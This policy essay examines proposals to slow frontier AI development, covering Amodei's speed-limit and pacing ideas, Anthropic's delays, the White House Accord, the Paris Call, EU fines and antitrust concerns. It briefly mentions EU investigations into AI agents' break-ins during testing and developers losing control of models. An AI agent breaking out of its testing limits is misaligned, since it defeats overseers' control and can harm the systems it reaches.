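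|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | Small, since a developer could report a high risk and release anyway |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block training or release | Large, because a developer couldn't launch sooner by skipping tests |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access inside each company | Indirect, by helping rivals trust one another |
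| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help improve the next one | Moderate, because using those days for testing costs the developer less |
| Pacing | No training or deployment past certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety | Large, if regulators can measure both |

The speed limit is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models faster and faster. It would remove only one disadvantage of longer testing, the loss of research that the model could otherwise have been doing. A developer could still sell a new model on the day it finished training. The two strongest measures depend on tests that can distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one, and Anthropic's trouble with its biology tests suggests that regulators would often get unclear results.

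Anthropic has also taken steps of its own, which Amodei calls experiments rather than permanent commitments. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. It has delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, and it has paused the general release of new frontier models until the software that detects misuse improves.

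Only the last of these directly delays a release. The delay is a real sacrifice, and it goes beyond anything Anthropic promised in its February policy to do if a close competitor is careless. But Anthropic decides when the software is good enough, so it could end the pause as soon as waiting becomes expensive.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks the 14-day wait is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where a slightly slower car is still heading for the edge. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the most dangerous systems. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, far less than the year or two Amodei wanted.

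Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, which is much closer. The true delay would be shorter in either case, because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited. A company that expects its rivals to race has reason to wait only briefly on its own but longer under a law that binds everyone. The gap between Anthropic's 14 days and its proposal is therefore not hypocrisy in itself, but it does mean that most of the benefit depends on Congress.

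### What the other developers have agreed to

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all backed Amodei's September proposal within hours, according to Parekh. Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Altman told his staff OpenAI was considering slowing down, which does not commit the company to doing so. OpenAI had delayed its Astra model the week before to strengthen its safeguards, but it decided to do so before Amodei's essay appeared, so the delay is little evidence of whether OpenAI would slow down together with other developers.

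OpenAI has since signed two joint agreements. The first was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
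- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements, and *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its contents as voluntary commitments. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

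The accord could still improve testing, since a board that receives a bad audit will find it harder to claim later that it wasn't warned. But it gives the auditor no power to hold back a model and sets no limit on speed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Huang signed the accord about two weeks after opposing Amodei's plan, which suggests that he didn't see it as a slowdown.

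The second agreement, the Paris Call, followed on 9 November. The full text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including those of France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI are not on the list.

Its firmest promises are that developers will disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks, and will build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which lets them judge when that is. They also agree to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so what this requires depends on each country's laws. The signers see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism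 would help" with sharing news of incidents.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA considers the Paris Call too weak. That criticism is fair about release dates, because the text contains no waiting period or penalty. The most useful part may be the promise to publish evaluation results in a standard format. If customers could compare developers' results, a developer that rushed might lose some business, though mainly over faults that customers care about.

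### What the European Union can require

European law gives regulators more power over releases. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models itself, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

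The developer in the earlier example was $130 million better off releasing its model without another month of testing, so an expected penalty above that would change its decision. The EU's limit on fines is based on turnover in the previous financial year. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, so a fine in 2026 could be at most about $138 million, which would barely be enough even if Anthropic were certain to pay it. In 2027 the limit will be at least $1 billion, because Anthropic took in more than $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A 13% chance of paying that much would be enough to change the decision. Losing access to European customers could cost far more than either fine.

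The law influences what a company sells more than what it does beforehand. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins during testing. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web. If they are right, a developer could be fined for releasing a model too early but not for losing control of one during testing.

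### Antitrust law

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to sell less or launch products later. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claimed the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. American courts usually want more evidence of an agreement than similar public statements, so the suit may fail. It could still make the companies' lawyers wary of any meeting where rivals discuss release dates.

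Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support, and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said that safety work does not need to wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue, and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The experts' caution is reasonable. In the payoff table, each firm earns $4 billion more when both slow down than when both race. That gain could come from having fewer accidents, which would benefit the public too, or from selling older models at high prices for longer, in which case customers would be paying for it. An exemption for sharing test results and warnings would carry less of this risk than one for agreeing on launch dates. A waiting period set by law would avoid most of the problem, because the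 companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal.

### China and the investors

Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China. If Chinese developers never waited, and each day of waiting set American developers back a full day, waits of 60 to 90 days per model would use up a six-month lead in two or three models. The actual loss would be smaller, for the same reason that the six waits would delay the frontier by less than their total length. But the calculation explains why Amodei combines pacing with strict controls on advanced chip exports, which slow Chinese developers down.

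Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Export controls may also make China less willing to join an agreement. No Chinese company signed either of the autumn's two accords. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This could help contain an accident, but it doesn't give developers in either country a reason to test for longer.

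Investors have paid for fast growth, and a joint slowdown would not postpone the $70.7 billion that Anthropic owes within a year. So far they have tolerated a short delay. Parekh noted that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei announced the November measures. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and buyers may have expected any new law to hold back Anthropic's rivals as well. The delay may also cost less than it seems, because Anthropic has been renting expensive computing at short notice and could instead serve customers with some of the capacity set aside for training.

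### Would pacing protect the leaders?

Karpf, who doesn't want Amodei to decide how fast the industry moves, pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. A company in that position could gain from rules that preserve the current ranking of developers.

Whether pacing would protect the leading developers depends on the rule. If everyone has to wait 90 days between models, a developer that is three months ahead keeps its lead and has longer to sell its products. A limit on capability, by contrast, stops the leader first and lets others catch up. Both of Amodei's proposals apply only near the frontier, so they spare smaller companies until they become serious competitors. Anthropic could then afford testing and embedded evaluators more easily than a new rival could. Karpf's objection is strongest against voluntary standards that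 the leading companies write at their own meetings, as the White House Accord envisages, and weaker against testing by a regulator that can block any company's models, including Anthropic's.

### Should a company that warns of danger stop?

On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The non-profit accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and cited the company's decision in February to drop its promise to pause even if others did not. More than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

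Amodei replies to such criticism that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz answers part of this by citing Amodei's admission that a company can influence others without being in first place. If so, Anthropic could give up its lead and keep much of its influence.

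The critics are right that Anthropic's warnings and conduct are in tension. It is much less clear whether Anthropic would help by stopping alone. If OpenAI and Google are only a few months behind and would carry on, stopping would gain the world a few months and remove one of the more careful developers from the frontier. An international agreement would address that problem, and Hiscott and Hendrycks report that a new public campaign, Team Human, is demanding one. But if the other developers meant what they said in September, a leader that visibly stopped would give them the assurance they lacked, and the world could gain much more than a few months.

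Anthropic's delayed training run is a small test of whether competing developers can slow down together. OpenAI and Google know it is waiting until at least January, and they could delay a training run or release in response. If they instead use the time to get ahead, they probably supported pacing in September as a firm in a prisoner's dilemma would, wanting its rivals to slow down while it kept going.
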